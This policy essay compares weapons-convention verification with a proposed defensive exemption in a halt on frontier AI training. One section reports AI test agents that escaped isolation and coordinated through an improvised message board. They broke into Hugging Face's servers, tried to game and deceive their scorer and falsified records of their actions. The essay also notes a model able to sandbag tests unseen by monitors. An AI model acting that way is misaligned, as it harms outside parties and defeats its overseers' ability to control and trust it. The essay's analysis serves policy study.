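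Ken Alibek alleged that scientists at Vector had combined genes from two viruses as a step towards a weapon, and that the vaccine project they described was a cover story. Vector's officials said they had been developing a vaccine. Researchers at the US Army's infectious disease institute used closely related methods to make vaccines, and Leitenberg concludes that no one can settle the matter from the two contradictory claims alone. Vector had been part of a real weapons programme, but an outsider who saw only the experiment could not have learned that from its results.

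### Five weapons sites among 1,005

Even a good check would produce many false alarms if states used it on every laboratory. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,005 sites around the world work with dangerous germs, that five of them make weapons, and that a check gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time for weapons sites and lawful sites alike. It would correctly flag four or five weapons sites, but it would also wrongly flag about 100 lawful ones. Nobody knows the true figures.

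| | Weapons sites | Lawful sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 5 | 1,000 |
| Alarms, on average | 4.5 | 100 |
| Sites cleared, on average | 0.5 | 900 |

Only 4.5 of the 104.5 alarms, about 4 per cent, would come from sites making weapons. A minister who heard that the check was "90 per cent accurate" might treat an alarm as close to proof, even though the site would still be about 22 times more likely to be lawful than to be making weapons.

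The check is still useful. Flagging a site raises the estimated chance that it makes weapons from 0.5 per cent to about 4 per cent, and clearing a site lowers that chance to about one in 1,800. A sensible government would respond to a first alarm by asking questions before making any accusations.

A second check, equally accurate and independent of the first, would leave about four weapons sites and ten lawful ones under suspicion, so 29 per cent of the suspected sites would be weapons sites. A third would raise the figure to 78 per cent, but by then the checks would, on average, have wrongly cleared more than one of the five weapons sites. Real checks are also seldom independent. If the first flagged a laboratory because the army ran it, and the second because it had guards, the second would add very little.

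Inspectors do better when they look for something that lawful sites almost never have. A search for weapons-filling equipment that found only half of the weapons sites but raised a false alarm at one lawful site in 1,000 would produce 2.5 genuine alarms for every false one. Inspectors also do better when a defector or an unexplained outbreak gives them a short list of sites to start from. If half the sites on the list made weapons, nine out of ten alarms from the original 90 per cent check would be genuine.

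### Why the inspection protocol failed in 2001

BWC members began negotiating an inspection protocol in 1995. By spring 2001 their chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a full compromise text. It would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes and certain other facilities. A new organisation would have visited declared sites, and a member could have asked it to investigate a suspected violation.

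According to Leitenberg, fifteen countries, including Britain, Brazil and Iran, reported on trial inspections between 1993 and 2000. The United States made a few more limited visits to its own facilities but did not publish the results.

On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that his government could not support the draft protocol and that no redrafting would change that. He argued that the protocol would do little to detect or deter cheating, and that it would endanger American biodefence and business secrets. The talks required consensus, so they stopped. That December, at the BWC's review conference, the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and delegates suspended the conference for a year.

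The American refusal ended the negotiations, but the text might have failed anyway, because other governments were still arguing about export controls and how intrusive the visits should be.

Mahley's first objection had some merit, because the protocol's inspectors would have faced the same problems of small stocks and shared traits as anyone else. They might still have made cheating harder, since a state would have had to keep its weapons work away from declared sites or prepare false records for them.

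Six weeks after he spoke, the *New York Times* revealed Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson. The draft protocol would also have required states to declare any aerosol test chamber of five cubic metres or more, and the two undeclared American chambers at Edgewood measured 70 and 155 cubic metres. The United States therefore had more to explain under the protocol than most delegates knew. This made the American case harder for others to accept in good faith, though it doesn't prove that officials rejected the protocol to hide these activities.

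### When inspectors learn too much

Inspections of a single technology can reveal too little about cheats and too much about everyone else. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain how this can happen by considering how easily outsiders can distinguish the technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how closely it is integrated into the economy and the armed forces.

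If outsiders cannot easily distinguish a technology's different uses, inspectors need detailed access to detect a violation. If the technology is also closely integrated with other activities, that access will expose unrelated secrets. Vaynman and Volpe expect arms control to be especially difficult when both conditions hold, because an inspection thorough enough to be useful would reveal more than states will tolerate.

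Inspectors can easily identify a shell filled with nerve agent by sampling its contents, without studying the rest of the army. Looking at the fermenters in a vaccine plant, however, would not establish the plant's purpose. Inspectors would have to examine the strains, the production records and perhaps the process itself, which would be valuable to a competitor. Pfizer therefore had reason to be alarmed by the Russian visits of the 1990s, even though it was not making weapons.

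A claim of defensive purpose is especially hard to check at a military defence laboratory. The best evidence that its work is protective may be its test results. These show which agents its vaccines, masks and detectors work against and which they don't. Publishing them would also tell an enemy which agents to use, so an honest government may refuse access to protect itself from attack. A refusal is therefore weaker evidence of cheating than it first appears, and a government that is cheating can refuse on the same grounds.

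Managed access eases the conflict between inspection and secrecy when inspectors have a narrow question. For example, they can establish that a machine does not fill shells even if its controls are covered. Managed access helps less when inspectors need to know why scientists altered a microbe, because the answer may be in papers that the state wants to withhold.

### The working group and the American AI proposal

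The current effort to strengthen the BWC began in 2022, when members set up a working group whose seven topics include verification. The group works by consensus. By the end of its August 2026 session, delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text of a draft report, at least informally, according to CBW Events, and they had finished the section on confidence-building measures. But agreement on any paragraph is provisional until delegates adopt the whole report.

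Serious disputes remain. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that Iran and Russia had objected at recent sessions, and that the United States questioned wording about whether verification arrangements might be legally binding. Delegates also disagreed about trade restrictions and how far later bodies should need consensus. Russia was pressing for attention to its proposal that states declare their military laboratories abroad, which is related to its complaint about Ukraine.

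The group holds its last scheduled session on 7–11 December 2026 and reports to a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". If adopted, the draft would create another working group, open to all members, to discuss compliance and verification, but it would not provide for inspectors.

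On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust", but he gave few details. Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests that AI software could translate and compare declarations, and check them against scientific papers, budgets and purchasing records. It might detect, for example, that an active laboratory had suddenly stopped publishing. Human analysts would then decide whether to ask about the change.

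Software could do this kind of sorting quickly, without anyone entering a laboratory. It could also help short-staffed ministries complete their declarations. But it would depend on the same incomplete evidence analysts have now. If it used only public declarations, it would miss the 74 that members had restricted, and it would tend to raise the most questions about the countries that publish the most. Members could give it access to the restricted declarations, but they would first have to agree on who would run it.

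Smith and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the idea had not gone beyond exploratory discussion. They point out that the BWC has no body or agreed procedure for testing and contesting a computer's findings. A system that scanned thousands of laboratories would also raise many false alarms, even if its error rate were low, and a government could selectively publicise them to discredit a rival.

Georgetown Security Studies Review recommends a voluntary one-year trial in which an accused state would see the reasoning behind an alarm and have time to reply in writing. If doubts remained, members could turn to consultations under Article V. This would be a reasonable way to handle an alarm that is probably false, but the accused state would still decide how much of its laboratory to show.

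## What defensive work means in frontier AI training

States have not agreed to halt AI training. If they did, some would probably ask for an exception for defence, as they did in the two weapons conventions. The drafters of that exception would first have to decide which training counts as defensive, which would be difficult because AI companies now offer defenders the same models they try to keep from attackers.

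### What a training halt would stop

A model like the ones behind ChatGPT consists of a huge set of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets in two main stages. During pretraining, thousands of specialised chips adjust the weights as the model processes an enormous amount of text. Post-training adjusts them further, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grading program rewards success. Inference means running the finished model, which normally leaves the weights unchanged. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time.

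*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats limits on training, post-training and inference as separate powers that governments might need. A training halt would stop models from improving but leave today's models in use, so once dangerous models exist, limits on training matter less than limits on inference.

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a halt of this kind, lasting perhaps ten years. Two of them described this "hardwired pause" in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making chips that can only run existing ones. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a simpler, temporary pause in the United States, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power for inference. Under either plan,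 a bank could still use an existing model to look for flaws in its own software without an exemption. A state would need an exemption only for work that creates new weights or changes existing ones.

Two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have already made such exceptions in voluntary pauses. OpenAI stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks after its models broke into another company's systems in July 2026. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer but continued smaller training runs and tests to check its safeguards, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 30 November, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and that dozens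 of engineers moved from improving the models to safety and related work. Each company decided for itself which work could continue. Under a treaty, rival governments would have to accept such a decision or find a way to check it.

### Three kinds of defensive training

Cyber defence would have the most obvious claim to a defensive exception. A developer can train a model to find flaws in software so that the owners can repair them before anyone exploits them. The nearest counterpart in biological defence is vaccine development, since in both cases the defender studies a means of attack to make it harmless. But the same model can also find flaws for attackers, whereas a well-made vaccine cannot be used to infect an enemy. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) concedes that such models can strengthen defences and also enable attacks "at unprecedented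 speed and scale".

If every state observed the halt, attackers' models would stop improving too, and defenders would have less need for new models. The case for an exemption would therefore depend heavily on the fear that somebody was cheating. That fear is reasonable, and it is one reason the BWC and the CWC allow vaccines and gas masks.

A state might also claim an exemption for research on making AI safe. Researchers try to make models keep to their instructions, and to detect and stop them when they don't. Their work resembles biosafety, which includes the filters, air pressure and procedures that keep germs inside a laboratory. Some AI safety research, such as writing software to monitor existing models, needs no frontier training, but some does. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes the better behaviour of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to changes at several stages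 of training, from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning.

Astra was also the most capable model that OpenAI had released widely. An inspector who watched its training could not have fully separated the safety work from the improvements in ability. The comparison with biosafety is weakest here, because a model that stays on track through a long task is more useful to everyone, including an army's hackers, whereas an air filter does not make the germs behind it more useful to an attacker.

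Developers also test their models for dangerous abilities. This is the closest AI work comes to threat assessment research, in which scientists make or study an agent as an attacker might. Testing a finished model requires only inference, but safeguards may cause the model to refuse tasks it could do, so developers also test versions without them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a "helpful-only" version of its latest model that had no safeguards.

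A government could go further and train a model specifically to attack power stations, to learn what protection they need. This would require an exemption, and the dispute over Project Jefferson would come up again. Reproducing an ability that a rival's model already has is easier to justify than creating a new one because a rival might think of it.

A halt might even require some of this testing. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives the example of a rule that stops training once a model's offensive cyber abilities reach a set level on an objective benchmark. A state would have to measure those abilities to know whether it was complying. The BWC, by contrast, has never required its members to find out how dangerous a pathogen could become.

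### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which it describes as two configurations of one model with "identical model weights". Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but its safeguards block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these safeguards for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. The previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, also shared one underlying model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 automatically passed some risky requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which could not carry them out.

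Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that the model behind the 5.1 pair could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It does not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. The same model powers Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's software for flaws and suggests repairs, so an inspector who examined the weights would find the same set behind both the security product and the possible help with weapons.

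OpenAI controls access to GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at its "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cyber work, and OpenAI planned to widen access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. During one test, Astra discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in a simulated attack. OpenAI wrote that it was reporting both to the software's maintainers. The decision to report the flaws made the discovery defensive, since Astra would have found the same flaws for a criminal.

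The safeguards have some effect. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent. Separate filters may stop some of the other 8.5 per cent. But both companies admit that their safeguards also block some legitimate work, which is hard to avoid because a security consultant and an attacker may type the same request.

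Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 accepts "unverifiable claims of authorization" somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another of its models. A user who claims to be testing his employer's network may therefore sometimes get help without proof. Vetting users in advance is a better safeguard, though it depends on how the company judges who counts as a defender.

That judgement would look different from abroad. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported that only certain American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at release, and Anthropic had said it was deploying Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government. It is sensible for a company to start with customers it can check, but a Chinese official would see a powerful means of attack in American hands and could not confirm that the organisations used it only to repair software.

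The companies also have a commercial interest in calling work "defensive". According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI sees sales of its models for "defensive cybersecurity" as a critical source of revenue. That would give the company a reason to argue for a broad exemption, though it does not make the defensive uses any less real.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an AI agent (a model that can act through software tools) has to exploit a flawed program to retrieve a hidden answer. To learn what the models could do and what safeguards they would need, the company ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

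Instead, agents contacted one another through an improvised message board and got online. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. No person had told them to do this. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible.

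At OpenAI's request, two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5 per cent came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

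The reviewers found that the agents had quickly worked out how to obtain the test's answers by cheating. But many expected the automatic scorer to reject those answers, and the agents' most common stated reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. They also tried to falsify records of their own actions to trick the scorer, but only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. OpenAI adds that its version of the scorer did not make the check the agents were worried about, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

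OpenAI puts more of the blame on agents that would not give up. Of the 898 tasks, there were 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The company had software for monitoring its models' reasoning but had not run it on these tests. It believes that the version it was using by late August, which it had improved with hindsight, would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the intrusion. An internal team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such warnings.

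The reviewers did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or check its report, because their agreement with the company excluded both. The claim about the improved monitoring software therefore comes from OpenAI alone. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also notes that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents, so outsiders cannot judge how much the instructions encouraged the agents' behavior.

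Nobody has produced evidence that the tests had any purpose other than finding out how dangerous the models were, but that purpose did not protect Hugging Face. In this respect the incident resembles a laboratory accident. It was harder to prevent than most because OpenAI had to contain agents that it had set to work breaking into software, whereas the anthrax spores that escaped from the military site at Sverdlovsk were simply carried by the wind.

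A training halt would not have stopped the tests, because they only ran existing models. OpenAI said in August that it responded to the incident by pausing some inference in its research systems as well as training. A halt that began before May might still have prevented the intrusion, because the research model mainly responsible was trained in May and June. During a training run that contributed to it, the model had increasingly received rewards for complex forms of cheating.

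The incident also helped OpenAI design a better test. The company took ExploitGym's hardest tasks and added decoys to see whether a model would attack the systems around the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. This is a fair argument for letting such testing continue during a halt. But OpenAI found that Astra can deliberately do badly on a test without its monitors noticing, at least when testers push it to. A good result is therefore less reassuring than one from a test on a germ, because a germ can't deliberately change how it behaves when tested.

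### Where the comparison with germs and chemicals fails

Several features of the two conventions depend on physical properties of the things they control, such as germs and nerve agents, and AI models do not share most of these properties.

| | Dangerous germ | Nerve agent | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making more of it | Grows from a small sample | Chemists have to make each batch | Anyone who has the weights can copy them |
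| Turning it into a weapon | Usually separate steps, such as filling munitions | Usually separate steps, such as filling munitions | New instructions or weaker safeguards may be enough |
| Peaceful uses | Mainly medicine and research | Very few | A great many |
| Scarce requirements | Few | Certain ingredients | For training, advanced chips and a great deal of electricity |

Copying AI models undermines the rule that a state may hold only the quantity its purpose justifies. Unlike an extra tonne of nerve agent, an extra copy of a model adds little unless its owner also has the chips to run it. The computing power available for inference would therefore be a better measure of quantity than the number of copies. In the Hugging Face incident, the danger came from running hundreds of agents at once, some with very large computing budgets.

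Copying also makes theft more serious. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, a forum post from February 2026, points out that nobody can take back leaked weights and that a thief can strip out the safety training. It adds that no one was yet known to have stolen a frontier model's weights. Someone who steals germs from a defence laboratory still has to grow them and find a way to spread them, while the thief of a cyber defence model needs computers to run it on, and having computers is much easier to explain than having a bomb.

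Because AI development has no filling stage, inspectors would lack some of their best evidence, such as the space for filling lines that visitors found at Soviet plants. A developer could turn a defensive model to attack by changing a few settings, then change them back before an inspection. An inspector could learn much more from records of what people had asked the model to do, but those records would also contain every user's secrets.

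A narrow exemption would be difficult to write because a frontier model has many uses. Chlorine also has many uses, but a waterworks that buys it does not get better at unrelated work such as designing aircraft. Anthropic reports that its 5.1 model improved on its predecessor in science, office work and several kinds of programming, and matched or exceeded it in cybersecurity. Rivals would know that a state training a frontier model for cyber defence would probably get many of these other benefits too.

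The chips and electricity used in AI training are easier to control than the equipment used in biology. Many countries have the equipment to make biological weapons, but only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article by three of the researchers behind the hardwired pause, argues that training a model well beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. During that time, a cheat would have to keep the world convinced that the chips were doing something else.

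This makes large training runs more like nuclear programmes than biological ones. Baker found that the strongest inspection systems in nuclear arms control had no known major failures, although an earlier system that concentrated on declared sites had repeatedly missed secret ones. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) likewise concludes that robust inspections have been vital and that their absence weakened the BWC. Negotiators of a training halt would have less excuse than the BWC's negotiators for omitting inspections, because inspectors would have something to count.

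The advantage has limits. The hardwired-pause researchers accept that outsiders might never detect someone training a small model on one computer, and that cheating could become easier to hide as training methods improve. Counting chips also cannot show why somebody is using them. Finding a large training run would prove a violation if a treaty banned all such runs, but if it exempted defensive ones, inspectors would also have to establish the run's purpose.

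### Two European exclusions

Two European agreements on AI already contain similar exclusions. Neither agreement halts training, so the exclusions only free governments and companies from other duties, such as assessing risks.

Article 2(3) of the European Union's 2024 AI Act exempts AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation, opened an AI convention for signature the same year. Article 3(4) of the convention excludes matters "relating to national defence". Under Article 3(2), a party need not apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", as long as those activities comply with international law and respect democratic institutions.

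Both texts use "defence" to mean military affairs in general, so neither would cover an army's AI for attacking foreign power stations or its AI for protecting its own country's. The BWC's word "protective" is much narrower, since it has never covered weapons that a state keeps to retaliate. A negotiator who copied the European wording into a training halt would exempt all military work, including offensive work.

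The word "exclusively" makes the AI Act's test stricter than the one in the Council of Europe's convention. *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the Act could still affect military AI where the technology also has civilian uses. A company that sold one system to both hospitals and armies could not avoid the Act by pointing to its military customers. But if it built a separate system for a defence ministry from the same weights, the Act would not apply to that system. This would give a government that wanted to avoid the Act's requirements a reason to keep its AI systems entirely military, which would also make them harder for outsiders to examine.

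## What the record predicts for a defensive exemption in an AI training halt

Suppose states agreed to a training halt but exempted large training runs "directly related to defence". The evidence for predicting what would happen is thin. It consists of two weapons conventions, a few exposed cases of cheating and some nuclear history, and it supports some of the five predictions below much better than others.

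*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists several writers who draw on the CWC and BWC in proposing limits on military AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) looks to weapons control for ways to separate permitted from prohibited uses of a technology. Writers who draw on these treaties usually conclude that inspections matter, and pay less attention to the exceptions. Wasil and colleagues, for example, mention the CWC's permitted uses only in parentheses.

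### Forbidden work under a defensive name

Some of the training that a halt forbids would probably continue under the label of defence. Soviet, Iraqi and South African officials all used that label for weapons work, although the Soviet organisation Biopreparat relied mainly on looking like a civilian business.

Under a training halt, a developer could no longer cite a civilian purpose for a large training run. If defence were the only lawful reason, a developer that wanted to keep training would claim it was training for defence. A model that finds flaws in software must be very good at reading and writing code, so a company could train the general model it wanted anyway, add some security tasks, and truthfully call the result a cyber-defence model.

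Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how states might later relax a cap on training. He expects organisations with money at stake to work hard to meet whatever condition the treaty sets, "irrespective of the intent behind it". They would presumably do the same with the conditions for an exemption.

Most governments that claim a defensive purpose are probably honest. The most reliable prediction, though, is that they would have much more reason to stretch an AI exemption than a protective one under the weapons treaties, because the exempt model could also help with almost everything else.

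### Suspicion and imitation

If a state kept its exempt work secret, rivals would tend to assume the worst and start similar work themselves. KGB officers told Soviet weapons scientists that they had to match a secret American programme, though this is weaker evidence than it looks because Soviet leaders may have wanted to expand their own programme anyway.

The pressure to imitate could be stronger in AI because governments have less time to find out what a rival is doing. Satellites can show that a large data centre is running but not what it is training. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a government that spent a year investigating a rival's site could lose its lead or fall much further behind. It would be safer for the government to assume that the site was training a model for attack and open an exempt site of its own, which would give the rival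 the same reason for alarm.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that without early agreements to avoid secrecy, countries may be unable to trust that others have no hidden AI projects. It mentions a possible ban on putting data centres in bunkers or on submarines, and suggests that a secret site would become much less likely if the major powers began tracking all AI chips now.

Openness does not always prevent imitation, however. Russian scientists published their work on vaccine-resistant anthrax in a journal, and American officials still planned to reproduce the strain in Project Jefferson. A state that announced a powerful cyber-defence model might likewise make others want one. Publishing the size and purpose of the run would at least stop them from imagining one ten times larger, provided they believed the figures.

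### Condemning a cheat and finding one

A clause based on the purpose of training would be useful mainly after somebody had exposed a violation. The CWC's general purpose criterion made the Salisbury poisoning illegal even though Novichok agents were not on the treaty's schedules. The BWC's intent-based definition did not help anyone find the Soviet programme. Bijl and colleagues consider that definition resilient enough to cover future technology, but they think the treaty's critical weakness is the difficulty of proving malicious intent and the resulting lack of verification.

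Training records might show that a supposedly defensive AI model had been trained for weeks to attack foreign power stations. That would be damning evidence, but outsiders might see it only if an employee leaked it. By then the state would have the finished weights and could have copied them to many places. Nobody could be as sure that every copy had been deleted as OPCW inspectors could be that a chemical shell had been destroyed.

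*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants a long halt. It proposes a draft treaty that avoids the need to prove intent. States would assume that the purpose of any unauthorised training above the treaty's limits was to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as an AI able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction. An accuser would need to prove only how large the training run was and that nobody had authorised it. If states could exempt themselves by claiming a defensive purpose, they would have to argue about intent again.

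The prospect of condemnation may still deter some cheating. Finke assumes that great powers in such an agreement would face only minor material penalties and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. If he is right, wording that lets other states condemn a state that cheats is useful. That wording would deter less if the cheating state expected to stay hidden or could block any formal finding, as Russia can in the Security Council.

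### Limits that inspectors can count

Caps are likely to hold where inspectors can count what is capped and visit the places that contain it. The CWC's one-tonne limit on Schedule 1 chemicals applies to substances that inspectors can weigh at declared sites. The BWC has no numerical limit and no inspectors. According to Baker, some nuclear arms control treaties required the United States and the Soviet Union to report the number, type and location of all the weapons that the treaty limited. Each country then checked the other's figures with satellites and visits. The strongest nuclear verification systems caught the few known attempts at serious violations.

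Inspecting declared sites alone is not enough. Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, and Baker credits that shock with persuading governments to strengthen the inspections. Syria's incomplete chemical declarations also showed the weakness of relying on what states declare.

AI chips are easier to count than germs. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres as small as the equivalent of about 10,000 Nvidia H100s, which are widely used AI chips. They are unsure about sites with the equivalent of 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

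A fixed cap on computation may become less restrictive over time. A tonne of nerve agent is as deadly now as it was in 1993, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years, an unchanged cap would permit models as capable as those that need 27 times as much computation to train today.

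In CEPA's *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, James Lewis doubts that anyone understands AI well enough to set durable thresholds like the payload and range figures in missile export controls. He considers calls for an AI agreement premature and would rather amend existing treaties. He also recalls that China, in conventional arms talks, was careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones.

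Negotiators could revise the cap as methods improved. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a review at least once a year. But each review would give governments another chance to argue for a cap that restrained their rivals more than themselves.

### From domestic use to war

A state that kept a capability for domestic use would probably turn to it in a war. The main evidence is tear gas, which governments kept for police use and which OPCW laboratories have since found in samples from the front in Ukraine. An army has to move tear gas to the front, but a cyber-defence team could start using its model for attacks the same day. A model that had learned to find flaws in its own country's power stations would also find some of those flaws in foreign stations that used the same software.

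Tear gas may be a poor precedent, because it is mild enough for a government to use on its own citizens and then persuade itself that soldiers may use it too. Protective laboratories have held nerve agents for decades, and there is no well-known case of an army taking them from such a laboratory to use in battle. A training halt also would not stop a state from attacking with the models it already had.

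The exemption would matter in war if it had given one side a newer model than the other. The other side's military planners would expect this and want their own exempt model in peacetime. Of the five predictions, this one has the weakest evidence, because that evidence comes largely from one kind of chemical.

### The case for an exemption

The strongest reason to grant an exemption is that states might otherwise refuse the halt. It is hard to imagine the United States signing a BWC that forbade vaccine research. Finke argues that a state is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty, particularly if other states cannot switch off its chips. When he weighs conditions for relaxing a cap, he ranks sovereignty above ease of verification.

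An exemption might also keep a frightened state from leaving. Finke would let a member withdraw with four months' notice, in case a country outside the agreement suddenly acquired enough chips to catch up. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft sets the notice at twelve months. During that time the agreement's governing bodies could take steps to ensure that the departing state did not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence. Forcing this on a great power would be difficult and perhaps dangerous, so other members might reasonably prefer that it stayed and trained one defensive model of a known size.

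The record of defence programmes also favours an exemption, since most are not known to have become weapons programmes. A total ban would end the work of all of them in order to stop a few, and a dishonest state might carry on after honest ones had given up their defences. Scher and colleagues reply that defensive technology is not enough, because some attacks may be far cheaper to make than to stop, and because AI models may be able to attack critical software before other models have helped to repair it all. This is a good argument against relying on defence instead of a halt, but it is much less persuasive against defensive work during one. The delay in repairing software is a reason to let defenders start early.

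Supporters of an exemption can also point out that a state willing to deceive would break a total ban too. The Soviet Union stretched the protective exception, but it also made and stockpiled weapons that Article I forbade outright. An exemption would still leave a cheating state with less to hide. It could train the model in a building that everyone knew about and conceal only the model's purpose, whereas under a total ban it would have to conceal the chips, the electricity supply and the staff for as long as the training lasted.

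If the choice were between a halt with an exemption and no halt, the exemption would probably be worth accepting. Much would then depend on how narrowly negotiators could write it.

### What MIRI's draft would permit

The MIRI draft would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP (computer arithmetic operations). It would allow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP under supervision. A state would have to report the code and data in advance, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no approval. Further training of models that already existed when the agreement took effect would have to stay below 10^23 FLOP.

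These limits are strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the threshold for the ban. To enforce the limits, states would have to keep any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected.

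The draft's articles on training and research contain no exemption for defence, though two provisions come close. One would let the agreement's technical body authorise "specific carveouts" for activities that its director-general judged safe, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP. The United States and China would each have a veto, so either could block the other's cyber-defence model.

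The draft would also allow lighter inspection of facilities sensitive to national security, with more automated checks and less access for foreigners. Scher and colleagues accept that the technical body would still have to verify that nobody was doing dangerous training there. This is a sensible concession to armies and intelligence agencies, but a government that wanted to hide dangerous training would probably do it in one of these facilities. The Soviet Ministry of Defence kept foreign visitors out of its biological institutes altogether.

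Unlike the BWC, the draft covers research. It would restrict work that materially advanced AI towards superintelligence or made the agreement harder to verify, including better general training methods, more efficient AI chips, and ways of training a model across many small sites. The technical body would place each restricted activity under monitoring or ban it. States could continue research for particular applications, such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but argue that better methods would otherwise defeat the limits on computation.

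Cyber defence is hard to classify as either permitted or restricted work. A program that checked one type of power station controller would be a particular application, but a model that could find unknown flaws in any software would need broad programming skill, which is also useful for building better AI.

### One request under five clauses

Suppose a government asks to train a model to find flaws in the software of its hospitals and power stations, so that their operators can fix them. The training would use 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the draft's limit. Whether it would be allowed depends heavily on how negotiators have written the exemption.

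| Clause | Who decides that the work is defensive? | Result of the request | What could a rival check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | Nobody needs to | Refused | Whether any run exceeded the ban |
| Purpose clause alone | The state itself | Allowed at any size | Very little |
| Purpose plus a compute cap | The state itself | Allowed up to the cap | The amount used, if inspectors can reach the chips |
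| One declared and inspected site per state | The state, with inspectors asking questions | Allowed at that site | The site, its chips and its records |
| Jointly run site | The partners | Allowed if the partners agree | Nearly everything, through its own staff there |

**No exemption** would be the easiest rule to enforce, but how much defensive work it blocked would depend on the rest of the treaty. Under the MIRI draft, the government could scan its software with existing models. It could also ask to train one of them further with up to 10^23 FLOP, a fiftieth of what it wanted. That might be enough for a useful tool. Miotti's treaty would be much stricter, banning the "civilian or military" development of models above 10^24 FLOP and their possession and use, so the hospitals would also lose most of today's best models.

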